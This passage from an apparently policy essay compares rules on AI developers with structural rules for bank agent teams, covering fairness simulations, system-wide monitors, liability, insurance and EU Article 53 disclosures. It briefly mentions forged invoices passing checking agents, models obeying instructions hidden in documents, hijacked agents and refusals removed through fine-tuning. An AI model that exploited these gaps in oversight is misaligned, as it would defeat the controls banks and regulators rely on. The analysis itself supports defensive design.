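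Their example concerns applicants with "thin files", meaning short credit records. A bank has less information about these people, so its estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. A cautious lender might lower each applicant's score to allow for this:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

λ measures how strongly the lender dislikes uncertainty. Suppose that two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.5, λ is 0.5 and the lender approves any score of at least 0.3. If the uncertainty is 0.30 for the first applicant and 0.65 for the second, their scores are 0.35 and 0.175. The lender approves the first and refuses the second, although its best estimate of both is the same.

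The local control in the example checks only that applicants with the same final score get the same decision. The lender passes this check every time, even if it rejects far more people with thin credit files.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated how such a gap might grow, using 200 credit components that assessed two groups with identical true creditworthiness. The uncertainty was 0.30 for one group and 0.65 for the other. All the components became more cautious about uncertainty in response to a shared signal about losses on the bank's loans. The researchers ran the simulation for 400 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

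The difference in approval rates between the groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41, although no component ever failed its local check. A gap of 0.41 could mean that the bank approved 70% of one group and 29% of the other. The researchers set a limit of 0.05 for the simulation, but this limit is not a legal threshold.

They then added a monitor that measured the gap across all 200 components. When the gap exceeded the limit, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and corrected the others in proportion to the excess. This kept the gap at 0.052.

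The components were simple formulas, not language models, and they did not negotiate or work together. The control system also had perfect, immediate information about the gap, whereas a real bank might not know which group each applicant belonged to. The simulation did not measure how much lending business a bank would lose because of the corrections. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not expect the size of the effect to carry over to real banks.

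The result is also weaker evidence against component rules than the title suggests. The local check missed the problem because it measured the wrong thing. Comparing each component's approval rates for the two groups would have shown a gap in every component.

In other cases, even a good component test would miss a disparity that only a test of the whole process would reveal. Suppose an applicant must pass five separate checks, and each one passes 95% of one group and 92% of the other. Every check keeps the gap between the groups within a limit of 5 percentage points. But if the results are independent, 77% of the first group and 66% of the second pass all five, a gap of more than 11 points.

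A second simulation in the same paper compared two monitors meant to give early warning of violations. One counted prohibited actions, while the other checked the mix of the agents' decisions against the expected mix. The second monitor typically raised the alarm 65 steps before a violation, and the first 12 steps before. However, the researchers had designed the simulation so that the mix of permitted actions changed before prohibited actions increased. At the payments bank, a sudden rise in rejected orders might give a similar warning, but a well-forged invoice could get through without changing the mix.

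Together, the simulations are a reasonable argument for monitoring the whole system, but they don't show that a particular arrangement of agents would lend more fairly. A rule limiting the gap in approval rates would address this harm more directly than one requiring a second lending agent.

### What structural rules fail to cover

A structural mandate has the opposite weakness, because it applies only to tasks that legislators have identified as high-stakes. If a model could help someone design a weapon, requiring banks to separate payment approvals would not prevent that. Adding more tasks to the list would not solve the problem, since the person misusing the model has no reason to follow the rule.

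Team designs also vary much more than a model developer's duties. A hospital, a bank and a power company would each need a different trigger, gate and safe state. A regulator might need separate rules for each, written by people who understand the work. One list of duties can cover the developer that supplies all three.

Both approaches make compliance hard to verify. Under a structural mandate, an inspector must repeat some of the work at every organisation, because two banks that bought the same product could give its agents different permissions.

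The table compares the two approaches for high-stakes uses of agents.

| | Rules on the model | Rules on the team's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated parties | Few developers | Potentially thousands of organisations |
| Harms reached | Dangerous capabilities in any use, but few mistakes specific to one task | Mistakes and misuse within the listed tasks |
| Ease of inspection | Few sites, but the regulator depends on the developer's disclosures | Easy for a release program, hard for a checking agent, with many sites |
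| Durability as models change | Compute thresholds age quickly, while duties to test and report last longer | Limits on who can act last well, while a required number of agents may not |
| Cost | High for each developer, but shared among all its customers | Lower for each organisation, but every one must pay |
| Openly released models | The developer has to act before release, because it cannot recall copies | The same gate works with any model, but does not bind private users |

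### A payment error and a private attack

If the bank's drafting agent makes 25 mistakes a year, a checking agent that catches 95% of them leaves one or two. If the developer instead halved the model's error rate, 12 or 13 would remain. Both measures together would leave fewer than one a year.

The better model would also help the developer's other customers, but the EU's model rules would probably not require this improvement. A misread account number costs one bank money but is not a systemic risk, so a developer could meet its duties without ever testing the model on payment orders. The structural rule is therefore more useful for this task.

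Suppose someone at home uses a model to break into a company's network. A mandate on banks and hospitals would not apply, because none of them is operating the agents. If the person uses the model through the developer's service, the developer can look for suspicious requests, close the account and train the model to refuse. Rules on models can require a developer to assess this danger before release and to reduce it.

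These safeguards are weaker for an open-weight model because the user can run a copy without the developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its refusals through fine-tuning. The developer's decision whether to release the weights then matters most. Many less capable open models would also fall outside the systemic-risk duties.

A structural rule could still protect the intended victim. If the intruder broke into the bank and took over its drafting agent, the release program would block any payment without a valid approval, but it would not stop the intruder from stealing clients' documents.

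### Rules on companies, autonomy and outcomes

Governments could also regulate the developer as a whole. Such rules could cover its security, its internal use of agents and how it handles incidents, even when no model is on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes thresholds for these rules based on revenue or spending as well as compute. A revenue threshold like California's spares small companies the heaviest duties, but a small company could still develop a dangerous model. For the invented bank, company-wide rules would have much the same weakness as model rules, because they would not control who at the bank can release a payment.

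Regulators could also limit how independently agents operate. Boddy and Joseph propose setting limits for each field of use, testing agents under adversarial conditions before deployment, and banning those above a maximum level of agency. Such limits might prevent an agent from pursuing a harmful goal for days, but would do little about a quick payment error.

Limits on individual agents can also miss the added risk of running many copies. Osogami notes that when several people run the same agent, at least one copy is more likely to find a harmful loophole. If the chance is 0.1% per run and the runs are independent, the chance over 1,000 runs is about 63%. Osogami is discussing limits on inference compute, but the point applies equally to limits on how many actions each agent can take.

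Rules on specific actions, such as requiring signed evidence before an irreversible payment, overlap with structural rules. Action rules also cover single agents, so they may be the better choice when a second agent would add little.

Liability rules would instead make a company pay for the harm it causes and let it choose its own precautions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, has called for AI liability rules alongside mandatory incident reporting.

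Liability works best when the company can pay for the damage. Suppose a checking agent costs a bank $50,000 a year and removes a 10% annual chance of losing $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000 a year, so the bank has good reason to buy the checker without a mandate. But suppose a company with $100 million in assets has a 0.1% annual chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $100,000 a year, and it would spend far too little on prevention.

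Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. Boddy and Joseph propose that insurers charge more for agents with greater agency, especially in sensitive fields, unless the company adds safeguards. They point out that car insurers once pushed for airbags. Insurers could likewise offer the bank a discount for a tested release program. However, they would struggle to price rare disasters because they have little data. It can also be hard to prove whether the model, the bank or another supplier caused a loss, which makes liability a poor substitute for a gate that prevents the loss.

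### Using model rules to supply data for structural rules

The two approaches can support each other. *The Agentic Regulator* proposes four layers of oversight for AI in finance: controls beside each model, controls across the firm, a regulator's own agents that monitor the whole market, and independent auditors. The proposal is untested, and the payments bank could start with something simpler. The developer would give the bank reliable information about the model, and the bank would use that information to design and test the team.

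The AI Act already requires some of this. *Article 53* requires a provider to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's summary includes the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, how to integrate it and the data used to develop it. It omits several things that would help the bank show that its checking agents are reliable.

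| What the bank needs to know | Who could best supply it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model is running and when it will change | The developer |
| How often the model obeys instructions hidden in documents | The developer, with further tests by the bank |
| Which test cases the model gets wrong | The developer or an independent laboratory |
| How often the checking agent approves forged versions of the bank's own orders | The bank |
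| Whether any order can bypass the release program | The bank |

Lists of individual mistakes would be more useful than overall error rates. Suppose models A, B and C each miss 50 of 1,000 false orders, and the bank wants two checking agents that must both approve every payment. If A and B miss 20 of the same orders, that pair lets through 2% of false orders. If A and C miss only 5 of the same orders, that pair lets through 0.5%. The bank couldn't tell from the overall error rates that C is a better match for A than B is, because all three models have the same 5% rate.

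If every mistake were published, developers could train on the test cases and thieves could study the orders that got through. An independent laboratory could instead keep the cases secret and publish only how many mistakes each pair of models shared. The bank would still need to test its own team, but it could avoid spending money on pairs that were likely to fail together.

The EU may not need a new statute to collect this information. Article 53 allows the Commission to amend the list of required documentation as technology develops. For example, the Commission could require developers to give notice before changing a model, or to report results from a standard test of hidden instructions. Developers would probably object to some of these requirements because of cost or confidentiality, and Article 53 protects their trade secrets.

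Open models would need a different arrangement. The Act exempts providers of freely licensed models from giving this documentation to companies that build on the models, if the provider publishes the weights and certain other information and the model does not pose a systemic risk. A bank could therefore choose an open model and receive no test results from its developer. But an independent laboratory could download the model and run the tests itself, and a regulator could require the bank to use only models with published results.

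Data on the components would also make the test of the whole team more informative. If the results for A and C predict that 0.5% of false orders will get through, but the bank's team lets through 3%, the connections between the agents are a likely cause. For example, the drafting agent might be leaving out a field that the checkers need. The bank's invoices might also be harder than the laboratory's. If the fault is in the model, the bank could tell the developer and use the AI Office's new reporting channel for companies that build on these models. The developer could then fix it for every other bank too.
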